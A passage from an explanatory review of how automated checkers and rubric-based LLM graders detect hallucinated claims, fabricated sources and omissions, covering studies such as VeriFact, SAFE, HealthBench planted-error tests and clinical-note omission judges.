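Not every checker splits the text. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, have a model compare a whole text with its input and assign one of four risk levels, from "no risk" to "high risk". They trained such checkers without any labels from physicians. GPT-4o wrote a clean version and a deliberately corrupted version of each text, then estimated how badly corrupted each one was. If d is the intended severity of the corruption, from 0 to 1, and c and e are the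 estimates for the clean and corrupted versions, the consistency score is

1 − [c² + (e − d)² + (e − c − d)²] ÷ 6

and only examples that scored at least 0.9 went into training. Suppose GPT-4o plants a dangerous error (d = 1) and then fails to notice it (c = 0, e = 0). The score is 0.67, so the example is dropped. This usefully removes cases in which the model never planted the error it was asked for, but it also removes the errors that are hardest to notice, which a checker most needs to learn.

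### Claim precision

The usual score for a report is its claim precision:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ checked claims

The file supports the credit memo's claims about revenue growth and interest cover, but not the customer loss of 9%, the explanation about prices or the industry survey. The memo's precision is 2/5, or 0.40, if the checker discards the labelled judgement that growth may slow, and 2/6, or 0.33, if it counts that judgement as unsupported.

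Discarding the judgement seems right, since the memo never presented it as fact. But discarding judgements also gives writers an easy way to raise their scores without new evidence. If the memo said "in the author's judgement, price rises drove the growth", that claim would also be left out of the count, and precision would rise to 2/4.

The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. The checker could count the industry survey as one claim, or count its publication in 2025 and its 5% figure for normal customer loss as two. Counting two claims lowers precision from 2/5 to 2/6, although the memo hasn't changed. Chung and colleagues got about 2.2 times as many claims by splitting summaries into atomic claims as by splitting them into sentences, so scores from checkers that split differently aren't comparable.

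Claim precision does not measure whether a report interprets its facts. "Interest cover is 3.1" counts as a fully supported claim whether or not the memo explains that the minimum is 3.0. Adding that explanation would raise precision from 2/5 to 3/6, but so would copying any other fact from the file, and deleting the three bad claims would raise it to 2/2. A memo containing only "Revenue rose 15%" scores 1/1 but leaves out everything the bank needs to know about the covenant.

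Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate, which is 1 minus claim precision. They check five random claims from each answer so that models that write long answers stay comparable with models that write short ones. This works well for comparing models over hundreds of answers but would be a poor way to approve a single report, since five random claims out of 200 have only a 2.5% chance of including the one about the invented survey.

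### How each step can fail

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove a qualifier. If the memo's sentence were "Cover would fall to the minimum if operating profit dropped by 3%", a careless split could produce "cover would fall to the minimum", which the file doesn't support, and the checker would flag a correct sentence. Splitting can also hide an error. The sentence about septic shock could become "the patient had worsening septic shock" and "the patient was intubated". The notes might support both, and nobody would check whether the shock was the reason for the intubation. The VeriFact program caught that error because its split kept the reason and the intubation in one claim.

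Lists cause a different problem. One summary that Chung and colleagues checked listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart, which together showed no sign of heart or lung disease, heart-valve infection or infection around the eye. The program extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. A heart ultrasound can't show that, and the summary wasn't meant to imply it.

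The step that discards uncheckable text can discard too much or too little. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in hospital summaries written by people were not checkable statements. Many were fragments or vague remarks, and others were instructions or a doctor's questions. When a language model rephrased the text as atomic claims, the share fell to 0.4%. But rephrasing can make text checkable by removing the doctor's doubt, for example by turning "pneumonia?" into "the patient has pneumonia".

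Checkers also miss evidence that exists. Fan and colleagues point out that a search snippet can omit the table or footnote that supports a claim, so SAFE may reject a true statement. VeriFact's accuracy depended more on the number of statements it retrieved from the notes than on any other setting. Accuracy was still rising at 50 statements, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. A bank's checker could make the same mistake if it searched the accounts but never retrieved the page of the loan agreement that sets the 3.0 minimum.

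A complete search doesn't help if the record is wrong. The VeriFact program treats everything in the notes as true, so it passes a summary that repeats an error from them. Chung and colleagues warn that hospital records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied forward.

Some of the most misleading claims cite a real source that doesn't support them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model described SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper. According to that paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

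This kind of error was much more common than an invented source when models could search the web. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found these failure rates:

| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

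The questions were deliberately hard and newer models have replaced both models, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current reports. Web search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the sources didn't support, partly, Fan and colleagues think, because the models couldn't open the PDFs they found. That pattern still matters to anyone who checks reports by looking up the references, as journalists did with the consultancy reports.

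A conclusion can also be sound when no single passage supports it. For example, "Interest cover is barely above the minimum" combines the cover of 3.1 in the accounts with the minimum of 3.0 in the loan agreement. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time will find it unsupported, which is particularly harmful because it penalises the interpretation that a good report should contain. The checker can approve the claim if it reads the passages together, provided the search found both.

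ScholarQA-CS2, a test of systems that write cited answers to computer science questions, partly avoids the problem by using two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations, taken together, fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their claim. The memo would do well on both if it cited the accounts and the loan agreement for its sentence about interest cover.

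### How checkers compare with experts

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how well the ScholarQA-CS2 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matches experts. At first, experts picked which claims to check in each report, but they often picked different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language technology assessed 80 claims that the judge had assessed, using the same excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the judge on 69% of claims and 75% of citations.

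In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge rated the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. If all 80 claims received a verdict, the judge and the researchers disagreed on about 25, and the judge was more lenient on about 21 of them. The judge would then have counted about 17 more claims as fully supported than the researchers did, inflating claim precision by more than 20 percentage points. A judge that erred equally in both directions could have the same 69% agreement and still give the right overall score.

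Claims from one system, Elicit, often confused the researchers. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations. Hwang and colleagues plausibly conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement, and they suspect that their reformatting of Elicit's reports made experts like those reports less. But real reports contain unclear claims too, so the lower figures, which include Elicit, may be closer to what a user would experience. Hwang and colleagues also don't report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim, so some of the remaining disagreement could be over claims on which two researchers would also have disagreed.

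Other studies report higher agreement:

| Checker | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 judge, claims | One researcher per claim, as far as reported | 69% (75% without Elicit) |
| ScholarQA-CS2 judge, citations | The same | 75% (81% without Elicit) |
| SAFE, content of sources | Consensus of two postgraduates | 81.8% |
| Checker by Fan and colleagues, content of sources | Consensus of two postgraduates | 87.9% |
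| VeriFact program, atomic claims | Majority of three clinicians, with disputes settled by others | 88.8% |
| VeriFact program, sentences | The same | 92.7% |

The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about content, so the checker by Fan and colleagues came close to matching them. The comparison covers only about 120 claims from ten answers. Checking these claims took the annotators around ten hours, mostly because they had to understand the papers first, which helps explain why such tests are small.

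In the far larger VeriFact study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians on each statement. On summaries written by a language model, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of sentences. The program's best results were 88.8% and 92.7%, and Chung and colleagues suggest from this comparison that it checks facts better than the average clinician.

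That comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because the program was compared with a settled answer while each clinician was compared with another clinician, who could also be wrong. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and rarely make the same mistake, they will agree on only about 88% of claims (0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88). So the clinicians may have been right on about 94% of the atomic claims, compared with the program's 88.8%. For sentences, the same reasoning gives the clinicians about 92%, roughly level with the program, which is still a good result for a system built from freely available models.

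Overall agreement is also high because many claims are plainly supported, and the clinicians themselves often disagreed about the rest. Among atomic claims from model-written summaries that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so the clinicians must rarely have been unanimous that a claim was not supported.

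The program was also poor at separating contradicted claims from claims that the notes didn't mention, and tended to label both "not supported". On summaries written by people, which contained information missing from the notes, merging the two verdicts raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points, but still only to about 79%. A doctor who edits a model's draft may also add information that isn't in the notes, so the program could be less reliable on drafts that a doctor has improved.

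Aali and colleagues tested checkers that grade a whole text, using 840 outputs graded by 12 physicians. The physicians agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.848. The best trained model had an F1 of 58.7% when it had to pick the exact risk level, but 84.9% when it only had to separate safe texts from unsafe ones. On the 90 outputs graded by several physicians, a statistical test found that GPT-4o's F1 was no more than five points below a single physician's.

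Training improved results on average, but it could reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, caught 8.6% of unsafe texts before training and 91.9% afterwards, but its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 44%. After training, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms (9.4%, down from 13.9%) but caught fewer unsafe texts (79.2%, down from 83.5%), and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

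### What a flag is worth

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a much more impressive figure in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They used OpenAI's o3 to find hallucinations in the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote before answering questions about patients. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 cases and judged that 97.22% of the hallucinations o3 had flagged were real.

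This is precision, which doesn't show how many hallucinations o3 missed. A result of 97.22% could mean 35 correct flags out of 36, or a multiple such as 70 out of 72. If it was 35 out of 36, o3 caught 88% of the hallucinations in a sample that contained 40, but only 35% in a sample that contained 100. Measuring the misses requires counting the errors in the unflagged material, and Wu and colleagues report no such count. Their result also rests on one expert, and it concerns reasoning traces, which may be easier or harder to check than finished reports.

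Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 2% of a report's sentences are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences. In 1,000 sentences there are 20 unsupported ones, of which the checker flags 16. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound sentences. The share of flags that are right is

16 ÷ (16 + 49) = 0.25

or about 25%. The same checker looks very different when errors are common:

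| Unsupported sentences per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 20 | 64% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 100 | 94% |

Tests often contain many more errors than real documents, because researchers need enough errors to measure. Aali and colleagues had models write faulty texts on purpose, and their accuracy figures imply that a little over half of the test outputs were unsafe. In that test, about 91% of the trained GPT-4o's flags were right. If only 5% of a hospital's texts were unsafe, about 31% of the model's flags would be right at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

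Ye and colleagues report 90.9% recall and 76.5% precision for contradictions in discharge summaries, on 1,103 sentences with model-generated errors, such as an aspirin dose changed from 81 mg to 325 mg. How that precision carries over to real summaries depends on the share of test sentences that contained errors. If it was a fifth, the false-alarm rate was about 7%. About 16% of flags would then be correct in notes where 1.47% of sentences were wrong, the rate Asgari and colleagues found for hallucinations. Real errors may also be subtler than generated ones, which would lower recall.

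A checker can save work even if only a quarter of its flags are right. In a 200-sentence report with four unsupported sentences, the checker in the table would flag about 13 sentences and catch about three of the four errors. Checking 13 sentences against the source is much quicker than checking 200. But reviewers who keep finding mistaken flags may start to dismiss them all, including the three correct ones.

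### Checking without a source

All these checkers need something to compare the report with. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for arbitrary errors, needs only the model. For a long text, it splits the text into claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asks those questions several times. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The entropy is

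H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. The more evenly they spread over different meanings, the higher it gets.

If asked ten times what the invented survey in the credit memo gives as normal customer loss, the model might answer 5% four times, 6% three times and 8% three times. H is then about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. This is a good reason to doubt the survey, even without searching for it.

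If a model has learned from business writing that price rises usually explain growth, it may give that answer all ten times it is asked why revenue grew. H is then 0, so the method doesn't flag the answer, even though the file contains nothing about prices. The method therefore misses errors that the model makes consistently. It can also flag correct answers, because a question with several correct answers will produce varied replies.

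The reviewer has to ask the repeated questions in new conversations. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation, probably because that answer was still part of the model's input. A reviewer who asks "are you sure?" in the original chat may get the same invented survey back and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

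## Planted-error tests of rubric grading

A claim-by-claim checker tests every statement it extracts, but a grader with a rubric looks only for what the rubric lists. To find out which errors rubric grading misses, researchers need answers with known errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests on medical answers. First, they took existing pairs of correct and hallucinated answers and varied the rubric. Then they planted errors in ordinary answers and scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Both tests measured paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

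### Three kinds of rubric and three graders

The first test used MedHallu, a public set of medical questions drawn from research abstracts. Each question has a correct answer and a plausible false one that a language model wrote. Farrow and colleagues began with 1,000 answer pairs but dropped 510 in which the correct answer made sense only alongside the original study, often because it used phrases such as "our findings". The false answers rarely had this problem, so a grader could have told the two apart without knowing any medicine.

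The graders scored the remaining 490 pairs with three kinds of rubric:

- A general rubric of 12 handwritten criteria, the same for every question, such as whether the answer is medically accurate.
- Rubrics from OpenRubrics, a model that writes about eight criteria for each question but aims for "universal principles".
- Rubrics from RubricHub, a method that writes about 29 criteria for each question, most of them naming particular facts.

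For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, for example, a general criterion would be that the answer is correct, and a specific one would be that it mentions an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas.

The table gives paired discrimination for all 490 pairs, with results for the 195 hard pairs in brackets. The hard pairs are those whose false answers fooled the most models in an earlier test.

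| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.641) |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.669 (0.580) |
| RubricHub | 0.785 (0.736) | 0.817 (0.767) | 0.826 (0.792) |

The RubricHub rubrics most helped Qwen3-14B, the weakest grader. With the general rubric, it scored the false answer higher in 47% of hard pairs and the correct answer higher in only 26%. A grader that lacks the relevant fact can still check for it if the rubric includes it.

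The general rubric sometimes outperformed more specific ones. GPT-4.1 did better with it than with OpenRubrics, and on easy pairs it beat even RubricHub, by 0.933 to 0.907. Three of the general rubric's criteria directly concern factual accuracy, and GPT-4.1 probably had enough medical knowledge to apply them. Tailoring criteria to a question seems to help little unless the criteria also contain facts.

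To test this, Farrow and colleagues used a language model to sort the 5,633 RubricHub criteria for the hard pairs. It classed 79% of them as fact-checking, meaning that a reference book alone could show whether an answer met them. Without those criteria, GPT-4.1's discrimination on hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The false answer won in about the same share of pairs as before. The researchers didn't remove the same number of criteria at random for comparison, so some of the extra ties could come from the rubric being much shorter.

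RubricHub also had an advantage, because Farrow and colleagues gave it the rest of the research abstract from which each correct answer came. A small model that only judged whether the abstract supported an answer did almost as well on hard pairs as the RubricHub rubrics. Few people who write a rubric for a real report have a text that so nearly contains the right answer.

### One planted error in each answer

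For the second test, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench (largely conversations with patients), HealthBench Professional (tasks written by physicians) and LiveMedBench (clinical cases posted online). Farrow and colleagues then planted one error at a time in its answers. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) and fabricated evidence.

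1. Two models decided independently which types of error could fit the answer, and only types on which they agreed went forward.
2. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the smallest edit that would introduce the error. It never saw the rubric.
3. A program checked that the edit stayed within limits for its type, and another model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. An edit that failed got one more attempt.
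4. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately, one criterion at a time.

The rubric must be hidden in step 2 because an error written to violate a particular criterion would test only whether the grader can apply that criterion. Errors in real reports may have nothing to do with the rubric.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked whether the errors mattered. They saw 117 pairs from HealthBench with the changed text highlighted, and two reviewers judged each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

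The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, hardly better than the 68% or so expected if each had said yes at random 80.3% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, unneeded urgency and extra diagnoses. Without these types, agreement was 84%. In one pair, the altered answer credited a correct statistic about hair transplants to an invented 2023 registry analysis. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent. The review therefore gives good evidence that wrong doses and similar errors were serious, but much weaker evidence about invented sources. It also included no harmless edits, so it does not show how readily the reviewers would say yes to any highlighted change.

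Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Since they count as half, they pull paired discrimination towards 0.5.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

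Some of the altered answers that scored higher probably did so by chance. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade the same HealthBench answers on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs, although the overall discrimination stayed almost the same. A changed verdict on one criterion is usually enough to turn a tie into a win or a loss.

### Why a wrong dose can leave the score unchanged

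One sample answer in Farrow and colleagues' instructions to the models advises an adult with a headache. It suggests paracetamol, up to 4 g in 24 hours, or ibuprofen, 400 mg every six to eight hours, and says when to see a doctor. If a rubric gave 5 points for recommending a suitable painkiller, 4 for stating the 4 g limit on paracetamol and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, the answer would score 12/12.

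If an error raises the paracetamol limit to 8 g, the answer no longer meets the second criterion and its score falls to 8/12. If an error instead raises the ibuprofen dose to 4,000 mg, a tenfold overdose, a grader who follows the list can still award 12/12 because no criterion mentions how much ibuprofen to take.

The doctor who wrote the rubric could add the ibuprofen dose, but the next answer might recommend aspirin or naproxen. Invented additions are even harder to anticipate. Nobody could have known beforehand to list a trial that never took place, or the invented industry survey in the credit memo.

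A broad criterion such as "every dose is safe" would cover all of these drugs, but the result would depend on what the grader knows and how carefully it reads. Specific criteria cover fewer possible errors but are easier to apply. When Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same HealthBench answers, pairs of models agreed on 88% to 91% of verdicts for criteria written for one question, but only 71% to 82% for criteria shared between questions.

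To measure the gaps, Farrow and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide which question-specific HealthBench criteria concerned the content that each error had changed. For 66% of the altered answers they examined, no criterion did. The table compares five types of error, and its last column is based on only 18 reviews per type.

| Planted error | Answers with no relevant criterion | Paired discrimination | Reviews that judged it to change care |
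|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait when care is urgent | 24% | 0.846 | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 45% | 0.774 | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 72% | 0.541 | 100% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 88% | 0.518 | 100% |
| Fabricated evidence | 95% | 0.516 | 50% |

A physician who reads a question about chest pain can see that a good answer must mention emergency care, so the rubric probably checks for it. Foreseeing every dose or blood-pressure target that an answer might get wrong is much harder. Every reviewer thought the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, but answers with these errors received almost the same rubric scores as answers without them.

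Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics can detect. The evidence broadly supports this, but a criterion does not always have to name the altered fact to help detect the error. For wrong treatments, the shared criteria discriminated almost as well as the relevant specific ones (0.667 and 0.677). A relevant criterion also did not guarantee reliable detection. Across all types of error, individual relevant criteria had a discrimination of only 0.609, compared with 0.541 for shared criteria and 0.508 for irrelevant ones.

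One reason may be that the panel counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug. A criterion that rewards any mention of ibuprofen would therefore count as relevant, although both 400 mg and 4,000 mg would satisfy it. Rubric writers can avoid this problem by putting the correct value in the criterion, as in "gives an ibuprofen dose of no more than 400 mg".

Writing more criteria doesn't solve the problem. HealthBench averages 11.45 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional only 2.16, which Farrow and colleagues think helps explain the many ties on HealthBench Professional. But within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties and no better discrimination. Extra criteria create more chances for the grader's verdicts to vary at random, and random variation favours the altered answer as often as the original. The two benchmarks also used different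 questions and graders, so the gap between 0.599 and 0.516 can't show what a longer rubric would achieve.

A better grader helps with some types of error. On a version of the HealthBench test with errors from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.656 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.608. The difference was much larger for unsupported extra diagnoses, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.780 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.512. Every grader stayed close to chance on wrong thresholds. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original higher in only 39.8% of all pairs, so replacing the grader would not have fixed most of the ties.

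### Adding criteria for known errors

One possible fix is to tell the grader which kinds of error to look for. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error descriptions into a criterion with a penalty of 7 points, about the average penalty in their HealthBench sample. GPT-4.1 then applied the new criteria to the original and altered answers.

GPT-4.1 often mistook real studies for invented ones when it graded the criterion for fabricated evidence. It marked the criterion as met in 90.6% of answers with a fabricated source and only 1.1% of the matching originals. But when Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real studies published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of them fabricated. It sometimes explained that a study must be fictional because "2026 is in the future". It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024, so its outdated knowledge was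 only part of the problem.

The original comparison couldn't reveal this because only the altered answer had an added source. A grader that penalizes almost any specific citation would do very well on such pairs, but it would do harm in professional work by marking down a careful memo for citing its evidence. Tests for fabricated sources therefore need a third version of each answer, with a real source where the fabricated one was added.

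The new criteria worked less well for other errors. GPT-4.1 caught 86.4% of answers that urged unnecessary emergency care and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of wrong doses and 16.7% of wrong thresholds. It also tended to confuse types of error. Among answers with a wrong treatment, 72.5% triggered a criterion for some other error, which could mislead an editor who relied on the label to make the correction.

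### Searching for evidence

The other fix was a simplified version of SAFE, which extracts claims and searches the web for evidence. Farrow and colleagues ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the original rubric. They excluded omissions because the checker cannot look up a missing statement.

The checker isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of errors that had not shown up in the rubric scores. It flagged all 35 fabricated sources and 30 of 36 wrong doses. The dosage criterion had caught fewer than a third of wrong doses, though in a different set of answers. GPT-4.1 was the judge in both tests, so the search results probably account for much of the difference.

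The drawback is that the checker also flagged material in 55.3% of the original answers. The paper gives two accounts of what that figure counts, and they have very different implications. The main text describes it as the share of original answers in which the checker flagged claims. Since answers contained about 32 claims on average, this could happen even if the checker wrongly flagged only 2.5% of sound claims:

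1 − (1 − 0.025)³² = 0.56

The notes to the detailed results instead describe a check on each claim as it stood before the error was planted. If the figure measures this, the checker rejected more than half of the original claims it tested, and a flag would be only weak evidence of an error. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct.

Farrow and colleagues rightly treat this test as a prototype. They wanted to try MedScore, a checker for medical answers, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and would have exceeded their budget. A long report could contain many times that number of claims.

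### Comparing two answers side by side

Separate scores often tie, so an alternative is to show a grader both answers and ask which one contains the error. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReFACT* with 1,001 science questions and answers from Reddit's AskScience forum. A language model corrupted each answer by reversing a fact or swapping a term, such as "DNA" for "RNA", and human annotators kept only the corruptions that were false but plausible.

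GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 when it judged one answer at a time to 0.53 when it compared two, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. The effect varied by model. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71% in the comparison, although its F1 fell. All nine models in the test are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current graders would do, but they are a good reason to test side-by-side grading before relying on it. Side-by-side grading would also be of limited use for a finished report, since a reviewer rarely has an error-free copy to compare it with.

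Wang and colleagues also asked the models to point to the error. GPT-4o located fewer than half of the swapped terms. When seven smaller models pointed to the wrong place, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the real error, and were often just prominent scientific terms. A grader can therefore be right that an answer contains an error and still direct the editor to a sentence that has no error.

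### How a grader can agree with experts and still miss the error

HealthBench compared its grader with physicians, and Farrow and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 partly because it had performed best in HealthBench's tests. In such a comparison, a physician and the model each decide whether the same answer meets the same criterion. This checks how well the model applies the rubric, but not whether the rubric covers the errors that matter.

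The headache answer shows how agreement differs from discrimination. A physician and a model each make six decisions when they apply the three criteria to the sound answer and to the one with 4,000 mg of ibuprofen. They can agree on all six, and both will give the two answers the same score. The physician may well notice the overdose but has nowhere on the form to record it. Agreement is then 100%, while the rubric's discrimination for this pair is 0.5.

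The HealthBench results suggest that this happens on a large scale. Only 8.1% of the pairs of a question-specific criterion and a planted error involved content that the error had changed. A grader could misjudge all of those and still be right about more than 90% of criteria. The three models that graded the same HealthBench answers also agreed with one another on 85% to 90% of all criteria, yet a tie was the most common result for each.

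The same gap can arise in business. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model graded answers against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average but satisfied the whole checklist on 49.6% of questions.

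For some questions, three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before they saw the automated rubric or its scores. This is a stronger check than asking people to apply the automated rubric, because an independent rubric can include points that the automated one lacks. But both rubrics may still list only what a good answer should contain, in which case an invented market survey would not lower the answer's score. The 88.4% is evidence that the model's analysis covers most of what instructors expect, but it doesn't measure how much of that analysis is true.

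A better validation would also ask experts to mark any serious error they find, whether or not a criterion covers it. The developers could then count how many of those errors lowered the score. Since experts miss errors too, the test should also include planted errors.

### From short answers to long reports

The main figure of 0.599 for HealthBench is an average over the errors that Farrow and colleagues could plant, and doesn't reflect how often models make each type. Fabricated evidence accounted for 23% of the pairs because many answers had room for an invented source. A different mix would change the average. Real confabulations may also be harder or easier to notice than edits written to fit a definition.

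Their list of hallucinations also includes omissions and failures to ask for more information, which are not confabulation. Without those two types, the HealthBench result is still about 0.59. The HealthBench result for fabricated evidence, the type closest to the credit memo's invented survey, is 0.516.

All the questions were medical, and the answers were much shorter than most professional reports. The median HealthBench answer from o3 had 492 tokens (words or parts of words), perhaps a page of text. Errors in longer answers affected the score less often. With errors from the same model, discrimination was 0.608 for o3's answers and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B's, which had a median length of 204 tokens. Length explained roughly 35% to 43% of the gap between the models. The rest could reflect other differences, such as the much lower quality of OpenBioLLM-70B's original answers.

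Long reports could therefore be harder to grade with a rubric, since a dozen criteria cover a smaller share of 200 statements than of 20. But a report on a known file has an advantage over an answer to an open medical question, because the bank already has the company's accounts and loan agreement and can write the correct figures into the rubric before the model drafts the memo. A grader could then catch a wrong customer-loss figure, but would still have to run a search to catch the invented survey.

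## Whether automated judges notice what is missing

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong dose, which a grader can miss but a careful reader can at least see and question. To notice an omission, a grader has to know what the source contains and look for it in the report. Claim precision covers only the claims a report makes, so it can be perfect even when the report has large gaps.

Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges notice omissions in clinical notes. The judges caught most statements that the researchers had added or altered, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

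### Building notes with a known gap

The test needed complete notes and copies that each lacked one known fact. All 98 clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. Researchers often treat a clinician's own note as the complete version, but these notes are unusable as an answer key because a judge that correctly reported a gap in one would lose marks.

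The researchers therefore started from the transcripts.

1. A model listed the facts that a complete note must contain, without seeing any note. Three model reviewers checked each list, and the researchers dropped lists with serious problems that a revision didn't fix.
2. A model repaired the clinician's note to match the list. (Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.)
3. Models found every place where the repaired note stated a chosen fact, and the researchers removed the fact. Models from two companies then checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

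The lists seem reliable. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the researchers had listed for consultations they wrote themselves.

Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the check. The researchers also deliberately made notes in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere.

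The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered content in the other 202. The main test used 495 pairs, because the researchers had used the consultations behind the other five to develop a prompt.

### Added content and missing content

Fox and colleagues compared eight judge designs that varied in three ways. The judge checked either support alone or both support and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers. Every design used the same OpenAI GPT model, which answered without reasoning first.

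| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
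| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Low scores on omissions were expected from judges that checked only whether a note's content was supported, since a note can leave out an allergy without containing an unsupported claim. But even judges explicitly instructed to check completeness reached only 0.54 to 0.63, and a judge given eight worked examples about omissions reached only 0.639.

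Physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to automated judges. The judges in Hussain and colleagues' study caught omissions more often than other errors, but partly because they flagged omissions so freely. They were also reading replies to a user's message, where a missing caveat is probably easier to guess than one missing fact from a whole consultation.

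### Why a pair is easier than a single note

Paired discrimination overstates what a judge can do in practice. Suppose a judge gives a sound note 9.0, a copy that omits the patient's allergy 8.8, and a sound but clumsy note about another patient 8.5. The judge has ranked the first two correctly. But a hospital has only one version of each note, and any score threshold that flags the copy also flags the clumsy note.

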